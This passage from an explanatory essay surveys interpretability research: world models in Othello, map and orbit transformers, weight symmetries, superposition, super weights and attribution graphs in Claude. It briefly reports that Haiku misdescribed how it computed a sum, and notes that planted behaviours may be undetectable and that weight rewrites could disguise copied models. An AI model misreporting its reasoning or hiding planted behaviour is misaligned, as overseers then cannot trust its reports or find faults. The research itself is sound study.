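A nonlinear probe could do some of the calculation itself, but it did badly on the untrained network, so training must have made the board much easier to recover. This still didn't show that the network used the information. To test that, Li and colleagues kept the list of moves the same but changed the activations in the middle of a calculation until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and wrong moves. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 it would have made if it had kept predicting moves for the original board. The method also worked on boards that no legal game could reach, with an average of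 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

Later work found that the representation was simpler than it had seemed. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), linear probes did well when they classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. "Mine" means the colour of the player about to move, which changes every turn, so a probe for black and white would have to combine disc ownership with whose turn it is. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the training with seven types of model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and also supports the claim that they learn the board.

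The 2024 investigation *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* found evidence that the network works out the board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. One such rule might be that if someone has just played A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied, the disc on B4 has been flipped. A programmer would write one rule for flipping discs and apply it in every direction from every square. The investigation couldn't rule out that the network had also learned one compact algorithm. A reader replied that many local rules may be close to the best that this design allows, which is plausible because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and can't run a loop for as long as it needs to.

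The local rules are compatible with the intervention results, since the rules describe how the network calculates the board state and the interventions show that it then uses that state. But the rules suggest that the network's knowledge of Othello is less unified than "world model" might imply, and a collection of local rules can have gaps.

### Routes through Manhattan

Researchers can look for such gaps by testing models off the usual paths. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, whose street network they reduced to 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The three sets of routes were shortest paths, slightly perturbed shortest paths and random walks.

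Between 96 and 99 percent of the transformers' routes between new pairs of points were valid, and 97 percent of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. A linear probe correctly identified the current intersection from the activations more than 90 percent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that scoring a model by how often its next move is valid can be very misleading. Suppose Connect Four is played on a board with 1,000 rows and 7 columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will nearly always make a legal move because columns are rarely full.

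Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. The model should allow the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and it should allow different continuations after routes that lead to different places. The shortest-path model scored only 0.10 out of 1 on the first test, and on the second it found only 20 percent of the continuations that should tell two places apart. The model trained on random walks was nearly perfect on the second test but scored only 0.50 on the first. A street map reconstructed from the random-walk model's directions had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Random errors added to true directions at the same rate did far less damage to the map.

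I expect the low score for telling places apart is partly unfair to the shortest-path model, because predicting shortest paths doesn't require giving much probability to legal turns that waste time.

Treating one place as two can't be excused that way, and it had practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1 percent of the shortest-path model's moves with other legal ones to simulate detours, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. With 10 percent of moves replaced, it fell to 8 percent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when half its moves were replaced.

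Training data seem to explain much of this difference. Random walks include the wrong turns that shortest paths leave out. In Othello, the network trained on random games likewise passed the stricter tests, while the one trained on championship games failed them.

### Orbits without gravity

Accurate prediction in physics doesn't require knowing the laws that produced the data. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that it moves in an ellipse, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse with a law of gravitation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer would learn the ellipse or the law. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, so every position became a pair of tokens. The model's predictions for new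 systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

Vafa and colleagues then looked at how the network generalised from a few examples of a new task. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should find it easy to learn the force on a planet, which depends only on the two masses and the distance:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers trained the network further on the true forces at 1 percent of the points on the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. In a larger version of the experiment, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions. The program found a different law for each of five samples, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The task was feasible, because a simple method that received the true masses, positions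 and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

The same work also explains part of the fragility in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network further to report the whole board, the board it reported often had wrong squares but exactly the right legal moves. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This is efficient for predicting the next move, but it hurts performance on tasks where the rest of the board matters.

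Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit result to the earlier study's set-up. Sorting coordinates into bins gives neighbouring positions unrelated starting vectors, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. They found that the earlier study's trained network had learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, a network can't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them. They instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up.

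The resulting network learned ellipses, as Kepler had. To get forces, they also had to shorten the context. For a small time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) + \Delta t^2\,\vec a(t)$$

where $\vec a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The last two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, provided that the network can work out the acceleration. With a long context, it can fit an ellipse to the whole path and never needs the force. When Liu and colleagues limited attention to the most recent positions, force representations appeared.

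This is good evidence that transformers can learn Newtonian mechanics from prediction. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, which read tokens and have very long contexts. Liu and colleagues also knew in advance that the law they wanted was local in time, and a scientist studying an unknown system wouldn't know which restrictions to impose. Both studies fit the view that training produces some way of predicting well, and that the data and design affect which one.

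### Why training creates features with no immediate use

If training only rewards the next prediction, it is puzzling that Othello networks represent squares that have no effect on the next move. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by following the gradients, the signals that tell the training program how to change each weight. They call a feature useless for the next token if a perfect next-token predictor could do without it. For any given position and layer, they split the gradient into three parts:

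$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from the prediction at the same position and favours features that help immediately. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions. Attention at later positions draws on the vectors at earlier ones, so an error ten tokens later can change what the network stores at the current position. The shared part exists because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a calculation helps at move 30, the network will also carry it out at move 10, even if it is no use there.

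To test the importance of pre-caching, Rofin and colleagues used "myopic" training, which blocks the gradients from later predictions to earlier positions. The network can still use information from earlier positions, but training no longer adjusts what those positions compute to improve later predictions. In one artificial task, the network had to find which token most often followed the token A in a random sequence. This requires something like an induction head, with one layer that records the previous token and another that uses the record. Myopic networks couldn't learn the task. Recording the previous token didn't help predict the random sequence itself, so myopic training didn't reinforce it.

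In a network trained on Othello, linear probes recovered the state of squares that affected the next legal moves better than the state of squares that didn't. Rofin and colleagues retrained the network and summed each gradient component's contribution to each kind of square. For squares with no effect on the next move, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero (95 percent confidence interval −4.69 to 2.74), while the pre-cached contribution (0.55 to 3.05) and the shared one (2.93 to 9.91) were both positive. This accounts for the mixed evidence. The network learns the whole board, but it gets less training signal for squares that don't yet affect the legal moves, so it represents them less reliably.

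Among small language models trained on children's stories, myopic models had a much higher loss than non-myopic ones (3.29 compared with 2.53), but probes found parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in both. Simple syntax therefore seems to come from predicting the next word, while coherent stories need information that the network stores for later. Although a model predicts one token at a time, training also rewards computation that helps it predict later tokens.

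### What good performance leaves open

A right answer doesn't necessarily mean that a system worked it out the way a person would. As part of a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues tested large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully specified the arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left exactly the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different judgements about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. A system that kept track of the possible arrangements would have scored 1.

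Their 2025 study also included a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the missing values. The models were not told that these values were forces. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in all three models' training data. The models may have known the law but not recognised that the problem was about gravity. Newer models may well do better on both tests. Even a perfect score would fit several explanations, such as memory of similar problems, a large collection of local rules or a compact model of the situation. To tell these apart, researchers need inputs for which the explanations predict different answers, like the detours in Manhattan, or interventions on the activations.

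Bad results also need careful interpretation, because a stricter test can miss something a model has learned. In the 2025 study, pretraining did not make the Othello transformer any better at treating identical boards alike when it learned a new task from a few examples (it scored 0.70 with pretraining and 0.71 without). Yet when Vafa and colleagues trained it to say which colour had more discs, pretraining raised its accuracy from 75 to 96 percent, so it had learned something about the board that it could use for a new purpose.

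## What matrix arithmetic leaves open and what it hides

Li and colleagues could read and overwrite every number in their Othello network, yet two years later other researchers were still working out how it calculates the state of the board. People who call weight matrices "inscrutable" must therefore mean that we lack some knowledge other than the numbers themselves.

### Opaque to whom, and about what

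Philosophers of science encountered this problem in computer simulations, which take more steps than anyone can follow. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque if something such as human nature makes it impossible for that person ever to know them all. What counts as relevant varies, since one mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down.

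On this definition, opacity depends on the person and the question as well as the system. A model can be more opaque to a customer than to its developer, and the developer may know how it adds numbers without knowing why it refused a request. Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people sometimes use "opacity" for a property of the AI system and sometimes for the situation of the humans who deal with it, so it is unclear whether they are worried about the same thing.

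Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) lists three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep their algorithms secret, many people lack the technical training to read them, and machine learning at a useful scale produces calculations that don't match the way people reason. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* objects that Burrell never defines opacity, and treats the mismatch with human reasoning as a variant of Humphreys's notion of opacity.

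In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel asks what remains hidden from a skilled person with full access. She separates knowing which algorithm a program carries out, how its code does so, and what happened when it ran on particular hardware and data. A person can know one of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a telescope on a balloon, and nobody could discover that by reading the telescope's software. Creel says that with a smaller neural network, someone who has the weights and an image can trace every neuron's response and predict how the network will classify the image. They still won't know why it gets the answer right or how much each neuron contributed, so they don't know the algorithm the network has learned.

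Humphreys suggested that a process would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that this could take longer than a lifetime. A person who did one multiplication per second for each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights would need about 5,500 years to produce one token. Even then, they might have learned very little. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and it isn't clear how anyone would find the turbulence or temperature in it.

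For a language model, we can separate four kinds of knowledge:

| What a person might know | With only a chat window | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The value of each weight | no | yes |
| The operations that use the weights | in outline | yes |
| What the numbers represent | very little | only where someone has worked it out |
| What the model will do with a new input | by trying it, or from experience | by trying it, and sometimes from knowledge of a mechanism |

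Someone can have one kind of knowledge without the others. For example, anyone who has used a chatbot can predict, without knowing any of its weights, that it will name Paris as the capital of France.

### What anyone with the weights can do

Anyone who downloads an open model can examine and alter it more fully than any neuroscientist can examine and alter a living brain. They can look up every weight, replay any forward pass and inspect every activation. The replay is exact if the software does the additions in the same order, but a different order can change the last digits because computers round their results. They can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in any weight or activation affects any output. They can also intervene, for instance by setting a weight to zero or by overwriting activations, as Li and colleagues did.

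Replaying a model's computation covers only one input. OLMo 2's vocabulary allows about 10<sup>100</sup> possible contexts of twenty tokens, so nobody can foresee the model's behaviour by trying them all. Creel adds that the only way to learn the output of some computations is to run them. Gradients describe the effects of small changes and can be misleading about large ones. An intervention can show that a number matters without showing what it stands for. Theorists have also shown that, even with full access to a network's weights, it may be infeasible to find every behaviour that someone has planted in it.

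Customers of a closed model lack even this access. They send text to a company's server and get text back, perhaps with some probabilities. This opacity comes from secrecy, Burrell's first source. It has nothing to do with matrices, since customers would know just as little if the server ran a short, well-commented program.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

Even when every value is in plain view, a single entry of a matrix often means nothing by itself, because very different entries would do the same job. Consider an attention head in a toy model whose vectors have only two entries. Let the vector at the current position be $x = (1, 2)$ and the vector at an earlier position be $y = (3, 1)$. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both identity matrices, the query is $x$ and the key is $y$. Leaving out the constant division, the attention score is $1 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 = 5$. Now replace the two matrices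 with

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query becomes $(4, 3)$ and the key becomes $(2, -1)$, so the score is $4 \times 2 - 3 \times 1$, which is 5 again. Six of the eight entries have changed, and the score hasn't. The same is true for any other $x$ and $y$, because

$$q \cdot k = (W_Q x)^\top (W_K y) = x^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K\right) y$$

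where $\top$ turns rows into columns. For both pairs of matrices, $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the identity matrix. The head's scores depend only on this product, so only the product has a meaning, and the entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are one of infinitely many ways to write it down.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) turns this into a general test. If rewriting the weights changes a quantity but leaves the model's function the same, that quantity is a property of the chosen weights, not of the model itself. The angle between a query and a key fails the test because it is 45 degrees with the first pair of matrices and 63 degrees with the second.

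Comparing two models entry by entry can go wrong for the same reason. Averaging the two versions of the toy head gives a score of 6.25, although each version gives 5. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure that aligns the matrices of two models before comparing or blending them.

In the original transformer, each query has 64 entries. Multiplying a head's $W_Q$ by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix doesn't change the head's function if $W_K$ is multiplied by a matching inverse, which leaves 4,096 numbers per head that can be chosen freely. The value and output matrices have the same freedom because they act only through their product, $W_O W_V$. According to Tran and colleagues, these changes and the reordering of heads are the only ways to rewrite such an attention layer without changing its function, apart from a negligible set of special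 cases.

Many current models have less freedom because they use rotary position encoding. This method groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score for two tokens at a distance $d$ is then

$$x^\top W_Q^\top \Theta_d W_K\, y$$

where $\Theta_d$ is the rotation that corresponds to the distance. It stands between the two weight matrices and stops most changes from cancelling. If the distance in the toy example corresponds to a quarter turn anticlockwise, the identity matrices still give 5, by coincidence, but the replacements give 10. Tran and colleagues show that what remains is a rotation and a rescaling within each plane, with the opposite rescaling for the keys. For a query of 64 entries, that leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Values and outputs keep all their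 freedom because no rotation stands between them. In models that also normalise their queries and keys, *WUSH-KV* (2026) finds that the only query-key change generally left is to flip the signs within a plane.

Someone who copied an open model could use rewrites like these to disguise the copy. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) tries to detect such copies by comparing quantities that the rewrites can't change.

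MLP layers have more limited freedom. Swapping two neurons' rows in $W_1$, constants in $b_1$ and columns in $W_2$ leaves the layer's output unchanged. The 2,048 neurons of one layer in the original transformer can be ordered in about 10<sup>5,894</sup> ways, so a neuron's number is arbitrary. With ReLU, one can also double a neuron's incoming weights and constant and halve its outgoing weights without changing the output. But one can't generally blend neurons the way one can blend the entries of a query, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that a rotation of the neurons can't be fully absorbed into the weights. It therefore makes more sense to study a single neuron than a single entry of a query, though a neuron needn't stand for one thing.

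The widest freedom concerns the residual stream. *SliceGPT* (2024) shows that one can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output. Choose any rotation $R$ of a space with as many dimensions as the stream. Multiply the embedding vectors and everything that layers add to the stream by $R$, and make every matrix that reads from the stream undo the rotation first:

$$W_1 \to W_1 R^\top, \qquad W_2 \to R\, W_2$$

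The neurons then receive the same numbers as before, since $W_1 R^\top R\, x = W_1 x$. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the rotation cancels before the nonlinear function and returns after it, so the function never acts on rotated numbers. The normalisation method RMSNorm divides a vector by the typical size of its entries, which a rotation doesn't change, but the older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries, which depends on the axes. *SliceGPT* therefore moves the subtraction into neighbouring matrices.

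Such a rotation can change practically every entry of every matrix that touches the stream. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove unusually large values so that models can run on four-bit numbers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports that the stream can also be mapped into a space with more dimensions without changing the model's function, so models with different numbers of weights can behave identically.

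### More features than dimensions

One might hope that some rotation of the residual stream would give every feature an axis of its own. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers often find features as directions in the space of activations. But a space has only as many axes as dimensions, and a network may need to represent more features than that. Storing them anyway, as directions that overlap, is called superposition. Yao and colleagues write an activation vector in this picture as

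$$h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength on the current input and $b$ is a constant.

Suppose a network has two dimensions for three features, A, B and C. It can space their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_A = (1, 0), \qquad d_B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A later layer can read out each feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction. The table leaves out the constant and gives each active feature a strength of 1.

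| Active features | Activation vector | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, its overlap with the others produces negative numbers, which ReLU removes. When two are active, each comes out at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and the output is the same as when none is active. So superposition works well if features seldom occur together, as is the case for most topics a text could be about. It also works better in larger spaces. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in size, so the space can hold far more than 512 features with little interference.

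Superposition makes single numbers ambiguous in both activations and weights. If the first entry of the activation vector is −0.5, the active feature could be B or C. Likewise, a neuron has a weight of −0.5 in the first row of $W_2$ whether it writes B or C into the stream. Rotating the axes can't remove the ambiguity, because three directions would still share two dimensions. Researchers have developed methods that try to recover the separate directions from many activations.

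### One matrix, many effects

Someone who knew every feature direction would still face the problem that nonlinear steps make a matrix's effect depend on the input. A small MLP layer with two inputs, two neurons, one output and no constants shows this:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With ReLU between the two matrices, the layer outputs the distance between its two inputs. Multiplying the matrices directly hides this, because it gives $W_2 W_1 = (0, 0)$, which would make the output zero for every input. For the input $(3, 1)$, the neurons receive 2 and −2, ReLU sets the second to zero, and the output is 2. For $(1, 3)$, the neurons receive −2 and 2, and the output is again 2. Raising the first input slightly raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second, although the weights are the same.

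For any one input, the active neurons define an ordinary matrix, which here is $(1, -1)$ for $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ for $(1, 3)$. But a layer with thousands of neurons has a huge number of these matrices, one for each possible combination of active neurons. To know which ones matter, an investigator has to know the layer's inputs, which depend on all the layers before it. Attention is similarly complicated because the effect of $W_O W_V$ depends on softmax weights that change with every text.

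### The super weight

*Cherry on Top* (Cui and Wang, 2024) reports that, across several families of models, most individual weights make very little difference, while a small subset has a disproportionately large influence. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case in Llama-7B, an open model from Meta. One number in an early layer, at row 3,968 and column 7,003 of $W_2$, is so important that the paper calls it a "super weight".

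Setting a single weight, called the super weight, to zero cut the model's average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1 to 35.1 percent and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights instead, some larger than the super weight, left accuracy at 69.2 percent and perplexity at 6.08. The intact model continued "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold" at a probability of 81.4 percent. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9 percent.

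Part of the mechanism is known. Neuron 7,003 of that layer has a fairly large activation, which the super weight multiplies into an enormous one at entry 3,968 of the residual stream. Since layers only add to the stream, this value persists through the rest of the model, whatever the prompt. Yu and colleagues removed the super weight and restored the enormous activation by hand. This recovered about 42 percent of the lost quality, so the weight must also act in other ways.

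Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect at the published positions in five models. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951. They then zeroed the two largest weights of this kind in each of five other models and found no measurable change. They conclude that the effect isn't universal, but this is weak evidence because they chose those weights by size. Yu and colleagues had located super weights by looking for spikes in the activations, and the one in Llama-7B doesn't stand out by size.

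A weight's importance was also a poor guide to whether a developer should adjust it. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the super weights and other top-ranked weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from 61 percent to about 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. In a single comparison run, training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64 percent.

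Larger parts of a network can be just as critical. Mixture-of-experts models contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output repetitive and uninformative.

The super weight is an exception to the rule that single entries matter little, but even its importance depends on the coordinates used to write down the model. Rotating Llama-7B's residual stream would mix that entry with the others in its column and could spread its effect over thousands of ordinary-looking numbers, without changing the text the model produces. By the test that Yao and colleagues propose, the single decisive number is therefore a property of the coordinates. Under any such rotation, it would still be true of the network itself that one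 neuron adds an enormous vector to the stream in one particular direction.

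## What reading activations has shown in large models

Rotating the residual stream changes a model's activations as well as its weights, so a single entry of an activation vector means little too. But each activation comes from a particular text. To find out what a direction stands for, a researcher can run the model on millions of passages, collect those whose activations point strongly that way, and look for what they have in common. The weights are the same for every text, and the same matrices hold the weights for all features, whereas only a few features are active at any one token. This is why most progress in interpreting large models has come from activations.

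Much of that progress comes from Anthropic, which can inspect its Claude models when outsiders can't. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us", meaning it doesn't understand how the models do most of what they do.

### From activations to a graph

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few feature directions. Its encoder gives each candidate feature a strength $f_i$, and its decoder adds up the directions $d_i$:

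$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Researchers may allow millions of features. Training finds the directions by minimising, over a huge number of activation vectors,

$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly. Training also keeps every direction at length 1, because longer directions with smaller strengths would lower the second penalty without changing the reconstruction.

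Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions from the superposition example, A, B and C, which cancel when added together. The vector $(1, 0)$ can be written exactly as either $d_A$ or $2d_A + d_B + d_C$. The penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $4\lambda$ for the second, so training favors the single feature. The penalty also causes some distortion by lowering A's strength. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a strength of 0.9 gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18. The total of 0.19 is less than the 0.20 for the exact answer.

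An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not the step that produced them. A transcoder imitates a step. It receives the input $x$ of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output from sparse features:

$$L = \Big\|\text{MLP}(x) - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to several layers. They call the result a replacement model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

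They used it to draw attribution graphs, each of which traces the model's steps on a single prompt. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The procedure goes like this:

1. The researchers run Haiku on the prompt and record its activations and attention weights.
2. They run the replacement model with the recorded attention weights. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, they add the difference back as an "error node". This makes the final output match Haiku's, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.
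3. With the attention weights fixed, they can calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. These contributions are the arrows of the graph.
4. They remove the weak nodes and arrows and group features with related meanings by hand.

In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both activate features that promote "Austin". Another arrow leads directly from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised association works alongside the two-step route.

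Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Haiku name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, Haiku answered "Sacramento". These changed answers are stronger evidence than the agreement between features in the middle of the network, because the method of intervention guarantees some of that agreement.

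### Rhymes, sums and opposites

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku started the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the corresponding word 70 percent of the time. Inserting the features at any other token had no effect.

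So a network that emits one token at a time can still choose a word several tokens in advance and write text that leads to it. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the tool missed them in the other poems or Haiku wrote those without planning ahead. The result suggests that what happens inside the model is linguistic, because the plan is a word chosen partly for its sound.

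Haiku uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other handles only the last digits, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which is not the method it had used.

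The same last-digit feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to predict the year of publication, since 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed Haiku's prediction to 1998. A component used for sums, citations and columns of figures deals with quantities, even though Haiku learned it from text. The finding rules out that Haiku memorised whole sums, but the component is still a memorised table of single-digit sums.

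The third case used prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". Of 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. The researchers then changed one ingredient at a time:

- They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym in the language of each prompt.
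- They replaced the size features of "small" with the temperature features of "hot", and Haiku gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- They replaced the features that identify the language, and the answer came out in the new language.

The synonym features took over only at about four times their usual strength, so the swap pushed the model well outside its normal range. A broader check compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. Features near the start and end of the network were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle overlapped much more between languages. This overlap was larger in Haiku than in a smaller model. English still has some advantage because the shared features connect more strongly to English outputs.

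This partly answers how much of the network is for language. The first and last layers seem to handle word forms, while the middle layers work more with meanings that aren't specific to any one human language. But "opposite of" is a relation between the meanings of words, so the middle layers still deal with language in some sense.

### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces in unusual detail the whole mechanism Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict line breaks. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts the breaks has to detect when a line is full, although it receives only tokens. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places.

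Haiku has ten features that each respond to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. Together they trace a twisted curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation between the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. A simplified version in two dimensions shows why a curve is useful. Place each count $c$ on a circle at the angle $c\theta$, with $\theta$ small enough that the counts don't go all the way round. Let an attention head turn the current count $i$ forward by $\varepsilon$ steps and take the dot product with the line width $k$:

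$$\cos\big((k - i - \varepsilon)\,\theta\big)$$

This product is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. If the model stored counts as points on a straight line, the product would be proportional to $i \times k$, which keeps growing instead of peaking near the edge. More dimensions let the curve bend more, which keeps neighbouring counts further apart.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ make this kind of turn. Several of them work together with different offsets, since a single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the likely next word are represented in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

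Two interventions support this account. Deleting the six-dimensional part of the activations that holds the count greatly affected the loss only where the next token was a line break. In a line of 42 characters, replacing the activation with the average for other counts changed whether Haiku broke the line or continued with "aluminum". Outside Anthropic, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the study on open models and also found features that rise and fall with position. A model's size alone didn't determine how well it placed the breaks.

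Alexander cited the Haiku result at Astral Codex Ten. It is a good example because a line break is a token, but the model predicts it by measuring and comparing lengths, which has little to do with grammar or meaning. The result only weakly supports his claim about world models, since it shows the model tracking one useful quantity.

### Concepts ready to be put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and others at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory that many specialised processes in the brain share selected information through a common hub, which makes it available for speech and deliberate reasoning. The researchers looked for something in Claude that serves the same function, and took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

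Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final layer's vectors at that position and later ones. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, normalising it and applying the unembedding matrix gives a score for every vocabulary item. A high score for "spider" means that activations like this one generally make the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. The averaging picks out concepts the model could mention in many contexts. The researchers define an activation's J-space component as the part that a small number of these word directions, usually 25 at most, can reproduce.

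For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swaps like this produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

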